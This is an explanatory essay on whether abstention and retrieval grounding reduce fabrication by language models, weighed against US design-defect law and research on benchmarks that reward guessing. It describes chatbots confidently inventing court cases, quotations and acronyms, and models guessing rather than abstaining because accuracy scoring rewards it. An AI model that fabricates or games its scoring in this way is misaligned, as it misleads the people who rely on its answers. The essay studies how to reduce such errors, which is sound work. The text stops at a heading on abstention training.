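# Do abstention and retrieval grounding reduce fabrication by language models at acceptable cost, and would they have prevented a particular harm?

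## What is the safer design said to be, and what must be shown about it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting which words are likely to come next. This produces fluent text whether or not it is true, and sometimes a model confidently describes something that does not exist. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a decision allowing an airline passenger to sue after the usual deadline. The chatbot supplies a case name, a volume and page number, a court, a year and two sentences of quotation. The citation is perfectly formatted, but no court ever decided such a case. The lawyer cites it in a brief, the judge looks for it, and someone bears the consequences.

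People harmed by an error like this may argue in court that the company could have built a safer chatbot. The two most obvious designs are a model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure and one that searches a collection of real documents first and answers from what it finds. In the lawyer's case, they would argue that the first model would have replied that it knew of no such decision, and the second would have found nothing to cite. How often the designs work that way, and with what drawbacks, has to be measured. An injured person also has to prove something more specific than that a design makes fewer errors on average, and American product liability law determines what that is.

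### What an error rate counts

A fabrication is a model's confident statement of something that does not exist or has no support, such as an invented court case. Researchers use "hallucination" more broadly, for many kinds of false or unsupported output. They define it differently in each study, and the hallucination rate they report depends on the definition.

Abstention means declining to answer. Coverage is the fraction of questions that a system answers, and risk, in the technical sense, is the fraction of those answers that are wrong. Tort lawyers use "risk" to mean the chance that somebody gets hurt, which a wrong answer does not increase if nobody relies on it. Retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, means fetching documents first and having the model answer from them. A system can do both by searching first and abstaining if the documents do not settle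 the question.

A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows how much the result depends on the denominator. The same model takes the test twice, once answering every question and once abstaining when its confidence is low.

| Setting | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all 100 | Wrong, as a share of questions answered (risk) | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
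|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Abstains when unsure | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 17% | 20% |

A report could give any of the three percentages in the lower row as the model's hallucination rate. The right-hand column shows the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it either got wrong or declined to answer. A model that never abstains scores 100% there if it gets even one question in a thousand wrong.

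Errors as a share of all questions is the easiest figure to improve, because even random refusals lower it. If the model had refused 40 questions at random, it would have kept, on average, 36 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. Its errors would fall from 40% to 24% of all questions, but its risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, would stay at 40%, because random selection doesn't distinguish bad answers from good ones. The abstaining model in the table did better than random refusal, withholding 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones. A claimant can truthfully tell a court that this model's errors fell by three quarters, and the maker can truthfully reply that one in six correct answers was also lost.

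For legal work, one must also choose whether to count answers or citations. If a memo cites nine real cases and one invented one, the fabrication rate is 100% counted by answer and 10% counted by citation.

### The test for a defective design

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is mostly state law in the United States, and judges created much of it. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the rules in Restatements, which courts may adopt or ignore. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, made sellers liable for physical harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if they had taken all possible care. The great majority of states adopted it. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, from 1998, divides defects into manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design; design defects;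 and inadequate instructions or warnings. CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reproduces the wording of these categories.

A chatbot that invents a case usually still conforms to its design, since other users get the same model with the same tendency. The natural complaint is therefore about the design itself. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, a product is defective in design when its foreseeable risks of harm "could have been reduced or avoided" by a reasonable alternative design, and when omitting that design makes the product "not reasonably safe".

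The word "reduced" helps claimants, because abstention or retrieval can qualify as an alternative without eliminating fabrication. The rest of the sentence makes their case harder to prove, because omitting a safer design is not unreasonable merely because the design exists. Two law professors, Aaron Twerski and James Henderson, drafted the provision as the Institute's reporters. They say in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they put the classic formula for negligence into plain words and left out the word "negligence" because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability. The claimant must identify a precaution, show that the maker could have adopted it at acceptable cost, and show that its absence caused the injury.

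They also designed the rule to exclude what they call category liability, a verdict that a whole class of products does more harm than good. The claimant must identify a safer version of the same kind of product. For example, removing the alcohol from drinks would make them safer for people who abuse alcohol, but useless to everyone else. A New York court dismissed a claim that the availability of light cigarettes made regular ones defective, because light cigarettes are not a substitute for regular ones.

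An AI company could try the same argument. A research tool that answers only from a library of court decisions cannot draft a wedding speech, so the maker of a general chatbot will call it a different product. The argument is weaker against a general chatbot that searches only when someone asks for legal authority. It is also weaker against abstention, unless the model abstains so often that people stop finding it useful.

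Under Section 2, courts judge a product as it was when the seller sold or distributed it, and according to Twerski and Henderson, most American courts do not hold sellers to knowledge that became available later. A technique that researchers first made workable in 2026 therefore does little to support a claim by someone misled by a 2023 model.

The two reporters found that in the overwhelming majority of states, a design claim reaches the jury only with plausible proof of an alternative design. They counted twenty-five states whose opinions rather clearly support section 2(b), but they had drafted the section themselves, so their assessment is not independent. CALI describes the provision as controversial, partly because it appears to require claimants to offer an alternative design, which had been optional evidence. Other critics object that it burdens injured people with technical proof.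 That objection has some force for language models, because the company holds the training records and internal test results. In a 2008 case about a car seat, the Supreme Court of Illinois declined to adopt section 2(b), though it borrowed the Restatement's way of weighing risk against usefulness.

California took another route in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), where its Supreme Court set out two separate ways a design can be defective. Ray Barker had jumped from a high-lift loader that seemed to be tipping, and a piece of falling lumber struck him. His expert testified that outriggers, stabilising arms fitted to some cranes and loaders, would probably have prevented the accident.

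Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers. The jury may consider the gravity of the danger, its likelihood, the feasibility of a safer alternative, the financial cost of that alternative, and its adverse consequences for the product and the consumer. For a language model, the gravity of a fabrication ranges from a wasted hour to a ruined lawsuit. Its likelihood is measured by a hallucination rate, so the choice of denominator matters. Feasibility depends on whether abstention and retrieval work outside the laboratory. The financial cost depends on how much the extra training, searching and computing add to the cost of each answer. The adverse consequence is that users no longer get some correct answers.

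The court recalled an earlier case about a car whose fuel tank exploded in a collision. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion, but a jury also had to ask whether the new position would be more dangerous in other, more common accidents. Similarly, a chatbot can put someone at risk by declining a question about two medicines when it would have answered correctly.

*Barker* is most distinctive for shifting the burden of proof to the maker. Once the claimant makes an initial showing that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its danger. The Supreme Court of California reasoned that the maker holds the technical knowledge about feasibility and cost. The maker bears the full burden of persuasion, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Careful conduct is not a defence, because the jury judges the product with hindsight. With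 the same benchmark results, a claimant could therefore lose in a state that follows section 2(b) for lack of proof about cost, but win in California because the company failed to prove that the cost was too high.

Under *Barker*'s other test, the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The claimant does not have to show an alternative design and can often rely on circumstantial evidence. A minority of states use this as their main test, but Twerski and Henderson argue that even in those states, claimants in ordinary design cases rarely if ever reach a jury without proof of an alternative design. They dislike the test, which they think comes down to the "jury's whim".

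The test could favor either side in a case about a chatbot. Most people do not expect a machine to make up a court decision with page numbers. But companies warn that their chatbots make mistakes, and a user who has read the warning may expect some. The court in *Barker* accepted that consumers often do not know how safe a product could be made.

Section 3 of the Restatement offers another way around the alternative-design requirement. When a product fails at the very thing it exists to do, as when a new car's steering fails on the way out of the dealership, a court may infer a defect from the failure itself. A legal research tool that invents a case seems to fit this rule. A general chatbot is a weaker candidate, since finding law is only one of its many uses. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes something similar for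 negligence suits. If a model clearly defeated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the claimant could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness, and would not need to show an alternative design at that stage. This is a proposal for courts to adopt, and it goes further than the existing rules.

### Proving the defect and proving the cause

A claimant under the Restatement must prove both that the design was defective, as section 2(b) defines it, and that the harm was "caused by the defect", as section 1 requires. Evidence that abstention or retrieval lowers the error rate bears directly on whether the design was defective, because section 2(b) concerns foreseeable risks across everyone who uses the product, and a fall from 40 wrong answers in 100 to 10 is plainly a reduction in risk. The same evidence bears only indirectly on causation, which concerns one person and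 one answer. In the table, 10 of the 40 wrong answers remain after the design change, so the claimant must show that the harmful answer was probably among the other 30.

California's shift of the burden does not remove this step, because the claimant must first make an initial showing of cause. The leading case on how strong that showing must be is the Supreme Court of California's *Campbell v. General Motors Corp* (1982). Florence Campbell, aged 62, was riding a San Francisco bus in a seat with no grab bar in front of it. The driver took a corner sharply while gaining speed. She reached out with both arms, found nothing to hold and landed on the floor on the far side of the bus. The trial judge ended the case after she presented her evidence. The Supreme Court reversed, holding unanimously that a jury could reasonably infer that a rail within reach would have saved her.

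The court did not require certainty that the missing safety device would have prevented the harm. Quoting the torts scholar William Prosser, it observed that when a child drowns in a pool with no lifeguard, nobody can be sure a lifeguard would have saved the child, but people know from experience that lifeguards commonly save swimmers. Requiring certainty would let a manufacturer win because it had left the safety device out.

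*Campbell* favors claimants, and a claimant suing over a fabricated citation would want to use it, but the comparison is imperfect. Everyone knows what a handrail does, and Campbell's outstretched arms linked the missing rail to her fall. Jurors have no such everyday knowledge of when a model abstains or what a search would have found. The Supreme Court of California contrasted the bus with an earlier car accident, where an appeals court had required expert testimony on which injuries a seat belt would have prevented. For a language model, the expert would have to present test results and connect them to the question this claimant asked.

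Negligence law has the same gap. Ramakrishnan explains that the company's carelessness must have caused the injury; showing that the company was careless and that its model caused the injury is not enough. He adds that courts sometimes require less proof of causation when strict rules would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants, or when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), a guide written from the defence side, stresses the strict version. It says that claimants must tie a specific feature of the system to a specific harm, and that evidence of feasible alternatives will probably decide their design claims.

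Some commentators doubt that design-defect analysis can work here. One difficulty, which National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) attributes to AI developers, is that nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming. This makes causation hard to prove, but it is much less of an obstacle to proving a defect, because courts already judge cars by overall accident records and by what the manufacturer decided and knew. Ramakrishnan sees no need for courts to look inside a neural network when they do not look inside a human driver's brain. Retrieval is also fairly easy to isolate, because an engineer can run the same model with search on and then off, and count the errors each time.

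### Whether a chatbot is a product

All of this assumes that the language model is legally a product. Product liability does not extend to services, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and information as products. In 2026 Ramakrishnan called the status of AI models and other software "currently unsettled". A Missouri appeals court has held that a ride-hailing app is a product, but a California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms are not. The California court still let negligence claims against the platforms continue.

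The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. In 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claims. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Arnold & Porter reads the decision as leaving open whether the app is a product. That is hard to reconcile with the judge's words, though the ruling came at the earliest stage of the case and was never appealed on the merits. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, according to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026).

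OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disputes this. In coordinated proceedings that began with twelve California cases, it describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service". Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has also told a federal court in Florida that the chatbot is not a product. These suits concern suicide, delusion and violence. Rinkerman notes that one of the Florida complaints lists false citations among ChatGPT's hazards, but the claim is about a mass shooting.

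The line drawn in *Garcia* is awkward for anyone suing over a fabrication, because an invented case is, on its face, an expression within the app. The claimant would have to argue that the invented words only result from the defect, which lies in a system that answers when it should abstain or writes citations without looking them up. Under that argument, which is a respectable one, the alternative design both shows that the product could have been safer and identifies a feature of the software, rather than a sentence, for the court to find defective.

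The kind of loss is a separate obstacle. Section 402A covers physical harm, and section 1 of the newer Restatement covers harm to persons or property. A lawyer who is fined, or a client who loses a case, has lost money. Arnold & Porter cites a December 2025 decision in which a federal court in New York dismissed product claims over online gambling because that state's law requires physical injury. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen the duty of care in negligence to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

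### Volokh's rechecking model

The idea of an alternative design can be useful even where product liability does not apply. In an early example, the law professor Eugene Volokh used design defect as an analogy for deciding when an AI company has been negligent in libel cases, which concern false written statements that damage a reputation. He did so in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy blog drawn from the draft of an article he published in 2023.

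Volokh gave an example from his own use of ChatGPT, in which he asked GPT-4 for ten American law professors who had been convicted of crimes. It listed two. For one of them, a real person, the answer mentioned allegations of plagiarism but no conviction. When Volokh asked for more about the allegations, GPT-4 produced an apology and a statement that it had found none. Most readers would never ask that second question. Volokh suggested that a reasonable alternative design might have the program automatically recheck its own work, at least where the text seems to accuse someone of misconduct.

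He also suggested that a program could check that any quotation it gives exists in its training data. If that proved infeasible, and if testing confirmed that models often invent quotations, the program could stop using quotation marks outside fiction and hypotheticals, since readers take the marks to mean that the words are real. The Volokh Conspiracy post acknowledges that some such claims might well lose because the alternative turns out to be infeasible or makes the product too much less useful.

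In rechecking, which is related to abstention, the model drafts an answer, checks it, and withholds it if it fails the check. Volokh's exchange shows that a second look can catch a falsehood, but not how often it does. The design's usefulness depends on how well a model can tell its own true statements from its false ones. A model that retracts both equally readily, just because someone has asked for more detail, would discard good answers along with bad ones.

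## Why do models guess, and does grading that credits abstention change this?

Volokh's rechecking design requires models to tell, at least roughly, their sound statements from their doubtful ones. If they can, it is odd that they state the doubtful ones at all. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026; preprint seven months earlier), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute this guessing to how developers train and grade models.

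In one example from the article, three chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. The article argues that the first stage of training produces errors like these, and that accuracy scores then discourage developers from removing them.

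### Errors from pretraining

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Some of that text is false, so the model repeats some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true.

Models guess because they learn to imitate text that states facts, including kinds of facts they can't work out. For example, if the training text never mentions a particular person's birthday, a model can't infer the date from the rest of the text. But the text contains many sentences that give birthdays, so a model that imitates it well will complete "she was born on" with some date, and 364 of the 365 possibilities are wrong. Models make far fewer spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns they can learn from other words.

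The proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Take a pile made up half of true statements from the training text and half of false ones picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. The theorem then says:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

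Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible but false ones, and the cutoff is 1/E. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, which pretraining tends to produce.

Both kinds of sorting mistake lead to written errors. A false statement above the cutoff has a high probability, so the model will sometimes write it. When true statements fall below the cutoff, a calibrated model still writes statements from below it about as often as they occur in the training text, and most of those it writes are false because false statements far outnumber true ones. For facts that follow no pattern, sorting is no better than chance, so the sorting error rate is close to one half and the bound on written errors approaches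 100%.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many such facts a model has missed. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear often in the text.

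In the full proof of this result, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the unavoidable errors concern facts that never appeared with an answer. The proof uses the facts that appeared once just to estimate how many of those there are, so the result does not mean that models forget whatever appears only once.

The theory explains invented citations less well. Authors and publishers publicize their work, so most references should appear in the training text several times, yet models are known for making references up. Kalai and colleagues suggest a different cause for these errors: a neural network stores a list of titles less reliably than a database would. The same is probably true of court decisions, at least those that later courts cite often. If so, a model may invent a case even though its training text contained plenty of real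 ones, which is a reason to look cases up.

### Are these errors inevitable?

The theory builds on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The theorem in that paper covers only pretrained models, and companies train their models further before selling them, which limits the paper's value to an AI company that might cite its title in court. According to the paper, this further training, called post-training, reduces hallucination but worsens calibration.

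*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* article, says more bluntly that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Its counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Santosh Vempala, the only author outside OpenAI, said in a talk that post-training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero (Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). OpenAI's post announcing the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

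The counterexample of a database with a calculator would prove less in court than it seems to, because it isn't a substitute for ChatGPT, just as a light cigarette isn't a substitute for a regular one. The question is whether a general chatbot can abstain at the right moments and still answer most of what people ask.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards a guess

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and usually report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A correct answer earns one point. A wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. Under this rule, a test-taker who wants the highest score should never abstain, and the proof takes two lines:

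1. Abstaining scores 0, while a guess with probability p of being right scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average.
2. Some possible answer has a p above 0, so the best guess always scores more than abstaining.

The second line assumes that the question has a correct answer and that the list of plausible answers is finite. The first assumption fails when someone requests a court decision that does not exist. An invented case and an honest "I know of none" would both score zero, so this kind of grading favors neither inventing a case nor abstaining. But a model that cannot tell which questions have answers still does best by guessing every time.

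Kalai and colleagues checked how common this scoring is in ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. The benchmarks included tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply might get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

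The survey is good evidence that the best-known scores in 2025 favored guessing, although ten benchmarks is a small sample and the article mentions exceptions. One test of social bias asks whether a Christian or a Muslim probably planted a bomb, when the only correct answer is that nobody can tell. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has reported a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error.

The article is weaker evidence that those scores are why models guess. It argues, plausibly, that developers choose training data, methods and finished models with benchmark scores in mind, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing this explains. OpenAI also says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

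### Putting a price on errors

The remedy in the article is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then scores, on average:

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when p(1 + L) > L. So the test-taker should answer only if p > t, where

t = L/(1 + L)

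The table shows this calculation for the article's three penalties and gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence, assuming the confidence is accurate.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Answering when 60% sure | Answering when 80% sure | Answering when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3/4 = 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 9/10 = 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

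(The preprint misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2.) A grader can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for an abstention. If t is 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct.

Both the penalty and the threshold are old ideas. Kalai and colleagues cite work on the trade-off from 1970, and some school examinations have long taken marks off for wrong answers. Their own proposal is to use open rubrics, which state in the test question how errors and abstentions will be scored, so that a model can adjust to the stakes as a student would. They want these rubrics added to the well-known benchmarks because developers pay much less attention to separate hallucination tests.

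The right penalty L for a wrong answer depends on how much a mistake would harm the person relying on it. The article contrasts a made-up acronym with a made-up elevator capacity limit. A lawyer who would check every citation anyway might accept a low penalty, while one about to file a brief would want a very high one. Someone has to decide how bad an error would be before the formula can give a rule for when to answer.

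### The two-answer filter

Kalai and colleagues then ran an experiment to find which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a safeguard. They used SimpleQA, a public test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a particular man was vice president. In February 2026 they put the questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A fifth model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers. The article names GPT-5, but the instructions for the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2, so there is some doubt about which of the two was tested.

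The safeguard was a consistency filter. The model answered the question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The user got the first answer if they did and "I don't know" if they didn't. The idea is that a model that has learned a date will give it both times, but one that is guessing will often give two different dates.

The article's main table gives scores, from which error rates can be calculated. The score equals accuracy when there is no penalty for wrong answers, and accuracy minus the error rate when the penalty is 1. GPT-5 scored 0.49 without a penalty and 0.05 with a penalty of 1, so it got 44% of the questions wrong. The next table gives error rates calculated this way for all four models when the question included no information about scoring. These figures could be off by about a percentage point because the published scores are rounded.

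| Model | Correct, without → with filter | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions answered (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

For the first three models, the filter removed about two thirds of the errors. It removed a third of Claude's, perhaps because Claude was already abstaining on a third of the questions and had fewer easy errors left to catch. The filter worked much better than withholding answers at random. If GPT-5 had withheld the same number at random, it would have given about 26 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 14, and about 30 correct ones instead of 42.

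With the filter on, a quarter of the answers GPT-5 gave were still wrong, because a model can make the same mistake twice. The filter would help the lawyer in the opening example only if the model named a different invented case each time. It also needs at least three calls to the model for each question, and comparing two legal memos is harder than comparing two dates.

### How an open rubric changes the choice

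A developer who installed this filter would drop in the rankings on an ordinary leaderboard, because accuracy fell for all four models. Even a modest penalty for wrong answers would change that. For GPT-5, the filter removes 7 correct answers and 30 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it raises the score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 7/30, or about a quarter of a point. For Gemini 3 Pro, which lost the most correct answers for each wrong one avoided, the penalty would have to be more than about half a point.

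Under the open rubric, the filter improves the score even when errors carry no penalty. Each cell below gives the score without the filter, then with it.

| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | "Errors cost nothing" stated | Penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
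| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The middle column partly reflects how the researchers set up the experiment. Abstaining is pointless when the system is told that errors carry no penalty, so for those questions they replaced the consistency check with a step that picks the better of the two answers. The top-scoring system in that column is therefore not the one that abstains. The comparison is fair, because a system given the rules can behave differently under different rules. The open rubric let the same product guess in an exam and abstain elsewhere, so the developer no longer lost rank by including the safeguard. But it did not make abstention itself compatible with top accuracy.

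Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess, so it had ranked lower under the usual scoring because it was withholding answers.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

The article also compares two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions. This comparison is more useful to a claimant because both models were real products from one company.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
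|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The older o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher on accuracy than the newer model, but it made nearly four times as many errors. A claimant could present the newer model as a safer design that the company has already built and sold. The company would reply that the models may also differ in training data and training methods, among other things, so the comparison does not isolate abstention as the cause of the lower error rate.

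The rows for forced guessing partly address that objection. When told to guess, the two models perform almost identically, which suggests that they have about the same knowledge and that GPT-5-mini's advantage comes mostly from abstaining. Compared with forced guessing, GPT-5-mini's normal behavior produced 5.8 fewer correct answers and 55.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, a far better tradeoff than the two-answer filter achieved for any of the larger models. But this compares two instructions given to one finished model, so it doesn't show what OpenAI changed in training or what else that change affected.

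GPT-5-mini is also unreliable. When it answered, it was wrong 57% of the time (20.8 out of 36.8). The figures vary between runs. In results OpenAI published earlier for the same two models, the newer model abstained on 52% of questions and got 26% wrong.

### Would new grading change the models?

These experiments, which involved no retraining, show that the scoring rule determines which safeguard looks best. This matters if developers choose safeguards by their scores. For the new scores to reduce fabrication, developers would have to adopt them, train or equip their models to do well on them, and end up with models that also abstain in ordinary use. The article makes a good case that the old scores are an obstacle, but it doesn't show that replacing them would be enough to reduce fabrication.

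The threshold rule may fail because it requires the model to estimate p, its true chance of success, reasonably well. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the scoring rule gives an incentive but does not ensure that the model can make this estimate. In the *Nature* experiment, stating a penalty of 1 improved the score of every unfiltered model, and with one exception the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four unfiltered models scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by refusing every question.

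In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even less response to stated penalties. They told models that a wrong answer would lose them anything from a fraction of a point to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered nearly every question, and telling them to use their own confidence to decide made almost no difference.

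The researchers then used the formula and each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer counted, instead of leaving that decision to the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, this raised the scores of all ten models they listed, but every score stayed below zero, largely because the models were overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89% even though it got most of the questions wrong.

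Models can also abstain more often without following the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the wording of Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced many more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold.

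Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. They still barely responded to the threshold. The models in the *Nature* experiment, which are far larger, adjusted somewhat, so Moon's result may not carry over to leading chatbots. It still means that a company cannot prove a model adjusts to the stakes just by showing that it answers "I don't know" more often.

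Developers could train a model directly to follow any stated confidence threshold. However, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier attempts to do this with one model as failures, and researchers disagree about whether the cause was the training method or the limits of a single model.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, which would be a problem even for a model that followed every stated threshold perfectly. They say that ordinary tests, which state no threshold, are closer to real use for this reason. The lawyer asks for a case without saying how serious an error would be, so the company would have to choose a default threshold, or the model would have to infer from the request that the stakes are high. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves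 out hedged answers such as "I would guess". And a legal brief contains dozens of claims, so the model may need to abstain on some of them and not others.

Adding a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess either. According to the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, accuracy scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search does not yield a confident answer.

### What OpenAI's researchers have conceded

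Kalai and colleagues disclose that three of the four authors work or used to work at OpenAI, and Vempala declares no competing interests. The proofs and arithmetic hold regardless of who wrote them, but the diagnosis deserves more caution because it suits OpenAI to blame public leaderboards that the whole industry shares. A company can choose how to grade its own models during training, whatever the leaderboards do. A claimant would add that a higher ranking benefits the seller, which is not among the factors *Barker* lists for a jury to consider.

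The researchers' statements carry more weight where they run against OpenAI's interest. The company would find it hard to argue that fabrication is unavoidable in language models after stating the opposite in a published post. The same post ranks errors as worse than abstentions, and GPT-5-mini shows that OpenAI could sell a model that abstains on most of the hard questions in one test.

The post also says that there is a "straightforward fix", a phrase that claimants are likely to quote. The phrase refers to changing how benchmarks are graded, which is easy. The post does not say that a general chatbot can easily learn when to abstain, or that users would accept the result. It also dates from September 2025, so it is weak evidence of what was feasible for a model sold in 2023, although the principle of penalizing errors was already half a century old by then. SimpleQA contains only questions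 about single facts with known answers, so neither the post nor the article gives an error rate for a request like the lawyer's, where the right response is that no such case exists.

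## How many errors does a model trained or filtered to abstain avoid, and how many answers are lost?

The comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini does not show what OpenAI changed to make the newer model abstain more. Other researchers have published their methods in full and reported how many correct answers each method loses. In selective answering, the model answers every question and a separate program withholds the doubtful answers. In abstention training, developers retrain the model to write "I don't know" itself.

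### Selective answering

The model writes an answer, and a program gives it a confidence score. The user sees the answer if the score reaches a threshold, and "I don't know" if it doesn't. The operator can adjust the threshold without changing the model. The two-answer consistency filter in the *Nature* experiment was a simple version of this.

Most of the difficulty lies in the scoring. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested four kinds of score:

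- Log-probability. While writing, a model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word. The program averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the final answer.
- Self-rating. The model reads the question and its own answer again, and the program records how much probability it puts on "True" as opposed to "False".
- Agreement between samples. The model answers the question ten more times, and the program groups the answers by meaning. The score is high if most of them fall into one group. Researchers call this measure semantic entropy.
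- A probe. A small classifier takes the numbers inside the network at the end of the answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. Developers first have to fit it on questions whose answers they know.

Self-rating is the closest of these methods to Volokh's rechecking model. Averaged over nine tests, 59% of the answers withheld using log-probability were wrong, compared with 75% for self-rating and 85% for agreement. The rest were right answers that the user never saw. Log-probability was barely better than withholding answers at random, because the models got about 55% of all the questions wrong.

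Zhang and colleagues trace self-rating to research from 2022 and semantic entropy to research from 2023. These dates help someone suing over a model sold in late 2023, but a research paper about short questions is only partial evidence that a company could have put the technique into a product.

### Abstention training

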